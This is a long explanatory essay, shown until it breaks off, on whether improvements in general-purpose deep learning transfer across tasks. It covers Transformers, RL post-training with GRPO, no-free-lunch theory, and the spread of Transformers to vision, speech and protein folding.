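# Do Improvements in General-Purpose Deep Learning Carry Over from Task to Task?

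## The claim, and three things "transfer" can mean

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, learns a task from examples. For a long time, each field had its own network designs, with different ones for images, text, speech and games. Most of these fields now use the same design, the Transformer, which processes a sequence of vectors by letting each position draw on the others. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Most leading general-purpose models are Transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

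People have concluded from this convergence that if every field uses nearly the same model, an advance in one should help the others. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, made this argument in a December 2021 thread. He wrote that when he started about a decade earlier, vision, speech, natural language and reinforcement learning (training by reward) were completely separate, and a researcher in one could not read the papers of another. Now everyone was working with nearly the same model, so improvements could "copy paste" across AI. *A unified modeling story for artificial intelligence*, a Microsoft article from about the same time, argued only that vision and language would both advance faster, because a common architecture would let the two fields share what they learned about modelling.

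*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford, gives a longer version of the claim. It calls the spread of the same methods across applications "homogenization" and describes it in three stages. From the 1990s, many applications could use the same learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, but specialists still had to write the code that turned raw pixels or sentences into usable features. Around 2010, deep networks began to learn those features themselves, so one architecture could serve many applications. After 2018, the trained model itself was shared, as researchers in language processing adapted Google's BERT, or one of a few models like it, to their own tasks. Any improvement or defect in such a model could then reach the whole of language processing at once.

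In Karpathy's thread, ideas transfer between fields, but each field still trains its own model. In the last step of the Stanford history, the weights transfer too. Both arguments date from before ChatGPT, and both are based on how similar the fields had become, not on a count of how often an improvement made in one field worked in another.

The word "nearly" is also somewhat doubtful. *Foundation Transformers* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) described a "big convergence" of architectures, but it proposed a single Transformer variant because language, translation, vision and speech each still had their own preferred one. These variants are similar, but an improvement tuned to one may fail in another.

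### What a Transformer does

A Transformer takes in a sequence and outputs probabilities. Text must first be split into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie," which is 36 tokens if split into characters and only 7 if split into words. But a vocabulary of whole words would have to be enormous and would still lack new words. Current practice is a compromise that uses common word pieces such as "ing" or "cious", with single characters as a fallback.

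The network then looks up the vector, or list of numbers, that it has learned for each token. It adds another vector for the token's position, because otherwise the input would contain no information about word order.

Attention comes next. From the vector at the current position the network computes a query, q. From the vector at every position t in the context it computes a key, kₜ, and a value, vₜ. The weight on position t is

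αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σₜ αₜvₜ. Suppose the scaled products for three context tokens come to 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the new vector consists mostly of the first token's value. Because the network learns how to compute queries, keys and values, it learns which tokens matter to which.

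The original Transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), ran eight such computations in parallel in each attention step. A feed-forward network follows attention in every layer. At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. The paper's translation system had six layers to process the source sentence and six more to produce the translation. After the last layer, the system converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

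The attention formula works on any data that a developer can turn into a sequence of vectors, not just text. Microsoft describes an early Transformer for images that cut each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treated the patches as tokens.

### How developers make a current model

Training begins with pretraining on a large general corpus. The network's weights are adjusted so that it better predicts a missing or upcoming piece of the data. That piece is itself the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as using billions or trillions of examples and running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model.

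Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, groups post-training techniques by where the correction comes from. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model demonstrations to imitate. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that a judge model trained on people's choices would rate highly. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the judge is a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check on a number. The model produces several answers, the program scores them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

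The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. The language model's training ends with RL on prompts whose answers can all be checked automatically, so it needs no learned judge, whose errors could swamp the signal. The developers run this stage twice, with the same recipe but no shared weights, to produce one version that follows instructions and a "thinking" version whose data includes harder mathematics.

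Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and their training rewards useful steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube", while a model with them checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and answered coffee.

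The same survey finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This shift matters for the claim because pretraining on the open web helps with many tasks at once, whereas post-training data usually covers a particular subject, such as competition mathematics or contract law. It is much less obvious that a gain there will spread to other tasks.

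### Method reuse, joint improvement and skill transfer

People who say that progress "transfers" may have any of three things in mind.

Method reuse, which includes Karpathy's copying and pasting, means that the same technique helps when someone trains a new model on another kind of data or task. Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer for translation, then trained one to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. It also did well, with both large and limited training data. The second model used the same design as the first but nothing the first had learned.

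Joint improvement means that a new model beats its predecessor on many tasks at once, whatever the cause. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Gemini 3, which Google announced with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Joint improvement requires a model that can do many things. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, so improving it could only make it better at Go. In November 2022 Karpathy compared earlier networks to special-purpose computers, and GPT to a general-purpose computer that people can reprogram with a written prompt.

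Skill transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another that the training left out. For example, OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to predict text, yet Bommasani and colleagues noted that it could do a passable job on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. But a large collection of web text contains translations, summaries and worked sums, so it is hard to know which tasks the training left out. The older term "transfer learning" is broader. It also covers cases where both tasks get some training, such as when a network learns to recognise objects in photographs and then receives further training to recognise activities in video.

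These can occur separately, and the most important distinction is between joint improvement and skill transfer. Suppose a laboratory buys twenty datasets, one for each of twenty benchmarks, and trains a single model on all of them. All twenty scores rise, but each dataset helps only its own benchmark. Without the contract law dataset, the law score would not have changed, and the other nineteen would have risen just the same. No skill has transferred between tasks, yet the release table looks exactly as it would if a single underlying advance had raised every score.

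Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets better at everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one someone must pay for every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does.

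Laboratories do pay for data subject by subject. Barber and Denain, in a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to score the result. Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model companies, according to another report by The Information, relayed by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article of September 2026, describes how doctors, lawyers and mathematicians are paid to write problems hard enough for the model to get wrong, and then correct its answer. Mercor's advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150.

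We would expect such spending in the contingent world, but it is only weak evidence for it, because a laboratory may buy legal data to be sure of a better law score and also get some improvement in medicine without buying medical data. Epoch AI makes the same reservation about RL environments, noting that developers may be investing heavily in them and also getting excellent generalisation across tasks.

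Method reuse can also occur alone. Two groups might train separate Transformers, one on protein sequences and one on speech, and both adopt a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Both models improve, but neither becomes useful for the other's task. Skill transfer also does not guarantee joint improvement, because training that helps one related task may worsen performance on several others.

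### The condition, and the evidence that bears on each kind

Careful versions of the claim require that the model already have some ability to do the task. The clearest reason comes from RL, where a model that never produces a correct answer never receives a reward to learn from. Verma calls this the "cold start" problem and recommends demonstrations first, then partial credit. These were not enough in Verma's runs with a model of 14 billion parameters (weights) on bugs that span whole code repositories. The runs became stable, but the model didn't learn, and the project switched to imitating a stronger model.

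Whether a model can solve a problem "at all" depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers report Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@N, the share that it solves in at least one of N attempts. If a model has a 1-in-500 chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its Pass@1 is 0.2%, which most people would call failure. But its Pass@500 is about 63%, so RL would have some successful attempts to reinforce.

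The condition can also make the claim too easy to defend, because whenever a gain fails to reach some task, a defender can reply that the model could not yet do that task. A fair test therefore needs a threshold set in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, listed household work by robots among the tasks general-purpose AI could not do. If better language models did not improve household robots at that point, that would be evidence against an unconditional claim but not against the conditional one.

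Each kind of transfer calls for its own evidence, and each has a lookalike.

| Kind of transfer | What would show it | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Method reuse | Fresh models in two fields, with and without the same change, on equal data and computation | Two fields that share a design because the software was ready to hand |
| Joint improvement | Successive general-purpose models on the same broad set of benchmarks | A release table that includes only the tests on which the new model leads |
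| Skill transfer | Training on one subject alone, with tests on other subjects before and after | Scores that rise together, as twenty separate datasets would also make them do |

Mathematical theory is mainly relevant to method reuse, because it can establish what any single method must assume about its tasks to do well on them. The historical record is also relevant to method reuse, but a field may adopt a new architecture and more data in the same year, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparisons with specialist systems, meaning those designed or trained for one task or field, measure whether a general model's joint improvement has gone far enough to make the specialist unnecessary. Rates of progress by domain show how evenly the improvement is spread. Neither these rates nor the comparisons with specialists can identify skill transfer without some knowledge of what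 went into the training.

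## What theory says about one method serving many tasks

Some theorems in machine learning seem to rule out a good general-purpose method. The best known is David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how accurately a method labels examples it has not seen. If there are two possible labels, such as spam and not spam, and all possible problems count equally, every method averages 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

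To see why, suppose each example consists of three yes/no features, so only eight different examples exist, and a method learns from six labeled ones. The two missing labels can be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and the theorem gives these four combinations equal weight whatever the six known labels were. Any pair of predictions is fully right in one case, half right in two and fully wrong in one, so every method averages half right, even one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

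The result depends on weighting all possible problems equally, which amounts to assuming that every label comes from a separate coin toss, so the known labels contain no information about the unknown ones. Specialist systems also average 50% over all possible problems. People who cite the theorem to argue that each field needs its own specially designed method, as many do, therefore need to add information about which problems actually occur.

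Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't rely on averaging over problems. They show that for every method, there is at least one problem on which it will probably do badly even though another method solves it perfectly. So no method is best on every possible problem. One method could still do well on every problem people care about, because the problem it does badly on may never come up in practice.

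### Why real data are different

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the most direct reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that real data are highly structured, that very different fields share much of this structure, and that neural networks already favour it.

Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 524,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. An average that weights all problems equally therefore consists almost entirely of patternless ones. They use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the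 labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

To show that real labels are different, they used trained networks to compress them. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 lets a program store that label in about 0.15 bits, while a coin toss needs a full bit. The program must also store the network, but on most of the datasets they tried, the total was still well below the size of the raw labels, which would not happen with random labels.

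The same reasoning gives a guarantee about new examples. If a rule h has a program of K bits and fits n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a 1,000-bit rule and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.06 with 100,000 examples and about 0.19 with 10,000. The formula has no term for the field the data came from, so a method that tends to find short rules has a guarantee in any field where short rules fit the data.

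More surprisingly, networks have this tendency outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless when the pixels are columns of a table. They still generalised well, and the guarantee from simplicity accounted for nearly all of their performance.

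They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than chance would. Some of the preference for simplicity therefore comes from the network's design rather than from training.

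This answers the theorem well, but it is not enough to prove the general claim about method reuse. A model can predict airline delays better than chance and still do worse than a method made for tables. Convolutional networks and Transformers both show the preference for simplicity, so it cannot explain why one should replace the other. A short program is also not always easy for a Transformer to learn. Goldblum and colleagues note that a Transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms. They add that other researchers found it failing on simple problems with a recursive structure.

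They also have an argument that does not require a single best network. Suppose a developer tries 100 million different models on a problem and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, its score on those examples will differ from its accuracy on new ones by less than 3.4 percentage points. This selection procedure is also one method, and it works across fields even if each field ends up with a different network. But this version of "one method serves many tasks" does not imply that an improvement to the Transformer helps everywhere.

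### Built-in assumptions against data

Every method must prefer some patterns over others before it sees any data, and researchers call these built-in assumptions its inductive bias. A correct assumption helps most when examples are scarce, because many rules fit them and the assumption eliminates most of the wrong ones. With plentiful examples, the data eliminate the wrong rules anyway, so the assumption adds little. An assumption that is only roughly correct can even do harm by excluding a better rule that the data would have supported.

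In image recognition, how well a general design works depends on how many images there are. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, does well on the small CIFAR image collections but poorly on the much larger ImageNet. A Vision Transformer, which assumes much less about how the parts of an image relate, does significantly worse than GoogLeNet on CIFAR but better on ImageNet.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that developers can avoid choosing between them by making the assumption soft, so that it discourages certain rules rather than making them impossible. They trained both networks and mixed their outputs, giving the Transformer a share c and GoogLeNet the rest, with a penalty that grew with c². The penalty kept c low when GoogLeNet fitted the data well and let c rise when it did not. The mixture combined the strengths of both networks at small and large data sizes. But it still contains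 GoogLeNet's built-in knowledge about images, because it includes the complete network. The experiment therefore shows that a general method can keep the benefit of such knowledge when data are scarce, but not that it can do without the knowledge.

*The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known essay on this trade-off, is about how it changes over time. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concludes that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers, he writes, work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve performance. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. In notes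 on the essay, Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert outsider, identifies search and learning as the general methods that keep proving most effective.

Sutton claims that built-in knowledge helps most when the computing budget is fixed and loses value as budgets grow. This is a generalisation from history, not a theorem, and it is hard to refute with any one comparison because it concerns what happens "ultimately". It also depends on computation getting cheaper, and cheaper chips do not produce more patients with a rare disease or more years of economic records. Where data are the bottleneck, as in some tabular datasets and biological measurements, built-in assumptions may stay useful for much longer. Sutton's claim is also about reusing a method across tasks, not about transferring skills learned on one task to another.

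### Why some success must come first

The condition that the model must already have some ability at the task follows almost directly from the math of RL.

Developers commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the training signal for answer i, known as its advantage, as

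Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare success. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

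If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains on batches of 512 problems with 16 answers each. The last column applies the formula to a batch of that size, assuming every problem has the same p.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Problems with a success, out of 512 |
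|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 8 |
| 0.01 | 15% | about 76 |
| 0.1 | 81% | about 417 |

This condition is therefore a matter of degree. When p is small, the chance of a useful group is close to 16p, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate gives about a tenth of the signal. Each success also makes further successes more likely, so training can speed up. Training stops completely only when p = 0. A network of this kind gives every token some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero for an answer that fits within the length limit, but it can still be far too small for training to make progress in practice.

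It is also hard to tell from a model's outputs whether its success rate is zero. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%. At that rate, about one in 22 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. A low test score also does not mean that the model will always fail on the training problems. In the *DAPO* experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters began near 0% on a 2024 mathematics competition and reached 50% after RL on a separate set of about 17,000 problems.

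Researchers usually discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *DAPO* keeps sampling problems until the batch contains only those with both correct and incorrect answers, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) imposes the same constraint. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that groups with identical rewards shrink the overall update and make it noisier. Adding this filter, after several other changes, raised the DAPO model's competition score from 42% to 50%. But it doesn't help with the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes these the most likely to be discarded, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of samples to the problem. The model can then learn from hard problems, but they may need many samples. At p = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of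 at least one success.

### Ways round the condition

Developers can also change the reward or the problems. One way to change the reward is to give partial credit. Cheng and colleagues, for example, reward a program by the share of ten tests it passes. A program that passes three tests then scores higher than one that passes none, so the group provides a signal even though no program in it has solved the problem.

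However, partial credit fails if it implicitly depends on final success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named tip. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of ten points each. Ordinary RL failed, as expected, and so did a method that rewards varied attempts. Two methods that reward individual steps also failed, because they score a step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. If that chance is zero both before and after the step, the step gets no reward. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three points, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

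Ordinary RL learned to solve the hard puzzles when the training data included an equal share of easier ones, with five branches of five points each. Puzzles that were too easy did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to try two and then commit to an answer, and with branches only two points long, it learned to look the answer up without ever backtracking. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Mixing all the difficulties also worked, so a developer need not know in advance which level is useful.

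In the run most relevant to carry-over, a model trained only on the puzzles with five branches of five points solved about 65% of the hard ones, none of which it had trained on. The skill transferred, though only between two sizes of the same puzzle, and this raised p from zero to a level where RL on the hard task works easily. Training on a related task can therefore help even when it doesn't fully teach the next task, because it may make direct training on that task feasible. *Reasoning Curriculum* applies this idea on a larger scale, starting with mathematics to prepare a model for broader reasoning.

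Any of these methods can fail. Verma's runs on repository bugs failed despite demonstrations and partial credit. Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to score the steps, which produced a non-zero signal at least half the time. The model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Training therefore needs some signal, but that signal also has to point towards something the model can learn. Prakash and Buvanesh's evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one small model, and they leave open how far it extends to mathematics and code.

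### When training on one task changes another

The success-rate condition explains when a model can improve at the task it trains on, but a theory of skill transfer must also cover tasks outside the training data. Cheng and colleagues offer a theorem that does. In their account, a model answers a problem by first choosing a strategy, such as "simplify the equation" or "check every case", and then carrying it out. RL on some problems changes how likely the model is to choose each strategy, both on those problems and on others it treats as similar.

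Write φ(x) for the vector of numbers, or features, with which the model represents problem x. The overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ is

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′)·φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which that strategy works. Let S be the set of strategies with the highest total. These are the ones that training favours for x′. Theorem 4.1 states that after RL, in the limit, the probability of using strategy z on the new problem is

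π_RL(z) = π₀(z) / π₀(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise

where π₀(z) is how often the base model used z on that problem and π₀(S) is the total for the favoured set. In words, RL drops every strategy that training does not favour and keeps the base model's preferences among the rest.

Suppose that on a new task the base model uses strategy A 30% of the time and strategy B 70% of the time, and that it always carries out either strategy perfectly. Training favours A, and afterwards the model uses A every time. If only A works on the new task, success rises from 30% to 100%. If only B works, it falls from 70% to 0%. If both work, it stays at 100%. The base model, the training and the similarity between the tasks are the same in all three cases, so similarity alone is not enough to predict a gain. It also matters whether the strategy favoured in training works on the new task.

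With more strategies, the theorem connects to the success-rate condition. Suppose the base model uses A 9.9% of the time, C 0.1% and B 90%, and training favours A and C equally. B disappears, and A and C keep their ratio, so A rises to 99% and C to 1%. If only C works on the new task, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the chance that a group of 16 answers contains a success rises from 1.6% to 15%. This makes the task much easier to train, even though the model has gained no new strategy.

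These all-or-nothing results apply at the end of training. Before that, the change is gradual. When training multiplies the odds of strategy A against strategy B by some factor on the training problem, it multiplies the odds on the new problem by that factor raised to the power of the overlap, so zero overlap leaves them unchanged. If the odds on the training problem have risen by a factor of 100 and the overlap is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise by a factor of 10. The model in the first example would then use A 81% of the time.

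In the same framework, if A and C both work on a training problem but the demonstrations use only A, imitation drops C, whereas RL, which rewards anything that works, keeps both. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates demonstrations, should therefore be more likely than RL to destroy abilities that other tasks need. The theory allows either method to help or harm, and in the same paper's experiments, RL on mathematics improved some other subjects and worsened others.

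The proof depends on strong assumptions. The policy is linear, meaning that its preference for each strategy is a weighted sum of frozen features. The training problems have orthogonal features, so learning one does not disturb another, although the proof extends to features that are linearly independent. The library of strategies is fixed. The formula holds in the limit where training runs to completion and the penalty for moving away from the base model shrinks towards zero. In that limit, a strategy that works on 99 of 100 equally relevant training problems vanishes if another works on all 100. No real training run would reproduce this so cleanly.

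Freezing the features is probably the most serious simplification. Real RL adjusts the whole network, so it can change which problems look alike to the model, and a better representation is one of the main ways practice on one task could help with another. The worked example also leaves out execution. A model that learns to make fewer algebra slips in physics problems may make fewer in economics without changing its strategy. The paper's formula for success on new tasks excludes this by assuming that what the model learns about carrying out strategies does not transfer to the new problem. The theorem also uses exact average rewards, as if the model could sample without limit, so the problem of groups with no successes never arises.

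The fixed library is the easiest assumption to check directly. Cheng and colleagues compared answers before and after RL on mathematics and found that 12.7% of the later answers followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Many of these routes may have been available to the base model all along, because a route it takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

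## How the Transformer spread from translation to other fields

Before 2017, the leading translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A recurrent network must finish each word before starting the next, so it makes poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once. Many of these systems supplemented the recurrence with attention. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, which put any two words one step apart and let the network process all positions of a training sentence together.

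"Attention Is All You Need" trained Transformers on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, the large version scored 28.4 for German. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.4 with more than three times the computation. For French, the large version scored 41.8, a record for a single model. The small version also beat every earlier system on German, but on French it scored 38.1, below all four earlier single networks in the comparison.

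Language models needed the fewest changes because text was already a sequence. OpenAI's GPT models learned to predict the next token, and Google's BERT learned to restore missing ones. Both could train on ordinary text instead of paired translations, which gave them far more training data. GPT-3 trained on hundreds of billions of words, according to Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* In the same article, the computer scientist Anna Rumshisky recalls that language processing had lagged behind computer vision until Transformers arrived.

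### Images

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, had dominated computer vision since 2012. Their design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced these networks with a Transformer designed for language, changing it as little as possible.

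A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per attention step. The Vision Transformer therefore cuts the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reducing this to about 38,000. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix turns into a vector that takes the place of a token's vector. As in BERT, an extra token's final vector serves as a summary for the classifier. The rest is a standard Transformer, and two of its three sizes come directly from BERT.

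This Vision Transformer starts with almost no information about an image's two-dimensional structure. It numbers the patches in a line, like words. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the grid from the data. Giving it each patch's row and column made no difference. In a quick test, it scored 64.0% with row and column numbers, 64.2% with plain numbering, and 61.4% with no position information.

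Its performance depended on the amount of pretraining data. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after further training on ImageNet itself.

| Pretraining data | Base model (86M weights) | Large model (307M) | Huge model (632M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 77.91% | 76.53% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% | 85.13% |
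| JFT-300M, 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% | 88.04% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformers did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, and the larger Vision Transformer did worse than the smaller one. With bigger datasets, the Vision Transformers did better than the ResNets. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

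The best Vision Transformer, with some extra refinements, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. The best convolutional network had reached 88.5%, but pretraining the Vision Transformer took only about a fifth of the computation. In the researchers' own comparison on JFT-300M, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets.

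They also built mixed networks, in which a ResNet processed the image before passing it to the Transformer. One of these scored 84.9% with less than half the computation that a pure Transformer needed for 84.15%. At about 15 times that mixed network's computation, the two designs tied at 87.12%. The ResNet's built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels therefore saved small models more than half the computation but gave large ones no advantage, as the trade-off between assumptions and data would predict.

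The Transformer's design carried over to images more easily than the training method that had made it so useful for text. GPT and BERT learned from unlabelled text, but the images in all three datasets above were labelled. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues copied BERT's method and trained the network to restore missing image patches, it reached 79.9% accuracy, two points better than with no pretraining but four points worse than with pretraining on labelled images.

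These tests also covered only whole-image classification. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that finding and outlining objects requires high-resolution images, and that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. The Swin Transformer, which made Transformers practical for these tasks, limits attention to small windows and works at several resolutions in turn. Both are features of convolutional networks, so much of computer vision adopted a Transformer that restored some of the assumptions the Vision Transformer had dropped.

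### Speech

In speech recognition, each position in the sequence is a short slice of sound. A program measures the strength of 80 frequency bands in each 25-millisecond window, and these measurements form a vector. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Conformer* that plain Transformers handled long-range context well but were weaker on fine local detail. The researchers therefore added a convolution after the attention in every layer and split the feed-forward network in two, with one half at each end of the layer.

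Gulati and colleagues trained their model on LibriSpeech, which contains 970 hours of labelled speech. On the harder of its two test sets, their largest model got 4.3% of words wrong, compared with 5.6% for a somewhat larger Transformer. They then undid their changes one after another while keeping the number of weights constant. Removing the convolution raised the error rate from 4.5% to 4.9%. Undoing the last change, a way of encoding the distance between positions, raised it from 5.0% to 5.6%. They call the convolution the most important difference, but on this test set the position encoding mattered at least as much. They had taken it from Transformer-XL, a language model, so an improvement made for text also helped with speech.

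The gain from the Conformer also appeared on other recordings. *Recent Developments on ESPnet Toolkit Boosted by Conformer* (2020) compared it with the Transformer on 25 collections of 10 to 960 hours. On one Mandarin collection, the share of wrong characters fell from 6.7% to 4.7%. But some of the Transformers, including the one tested on that collection, were trained with less data augmentation (artificial variation of the recordings), so the Conformer's design does not account for all of the gain.

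For OpenAI's Whisper, Radford, Kim and colleagues instead chose an off-the-shelf Transformer "to avoid confounding our findings with model improvements" (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its only convolution layers are two at the input, which reduce the 3,000 overlapping windows of a 30-second clip to 1,500 positions. They trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, about 700 times as much as LibriSpeech. Without any training on the standard benchmarks, Whisper was often competitive with earlier systems that had trained on them. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 review, concludes that large and varied data can be a powerful substitute for careful curation and complex training objectives.

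Whisper shows that a speech recognition model with enough training data does not need convolution in every layer. Finding out whether convolution would still help would require training a Conformer on the same audio. OpenAI also still needed to know a good deal about speech, though some of that expertise had moved from designing the network to choosing its data. Many transcripts online come from other speech recognition programs, so the developers wrote filters to detect them, for example by looking for text in all capitals or without commas. They also checked that the spoken and written languages matched, and listed the sources with the highest error rates for inspection by hand.

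### Proteins, control and image generation

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein, changed the Transformer much more. Its input is the protein's sequence of amino acids lined up with the sequences of related proteins, which forms a table instead of a line. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology* explains that the network applies attention along the rows and columns of this table. The network also keeps a second table, with a vector for every pair of amino acids, and refines the two together. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes a separate module that then represents each amino acid as a triangle of three atoms and moves the triangles into place in space.

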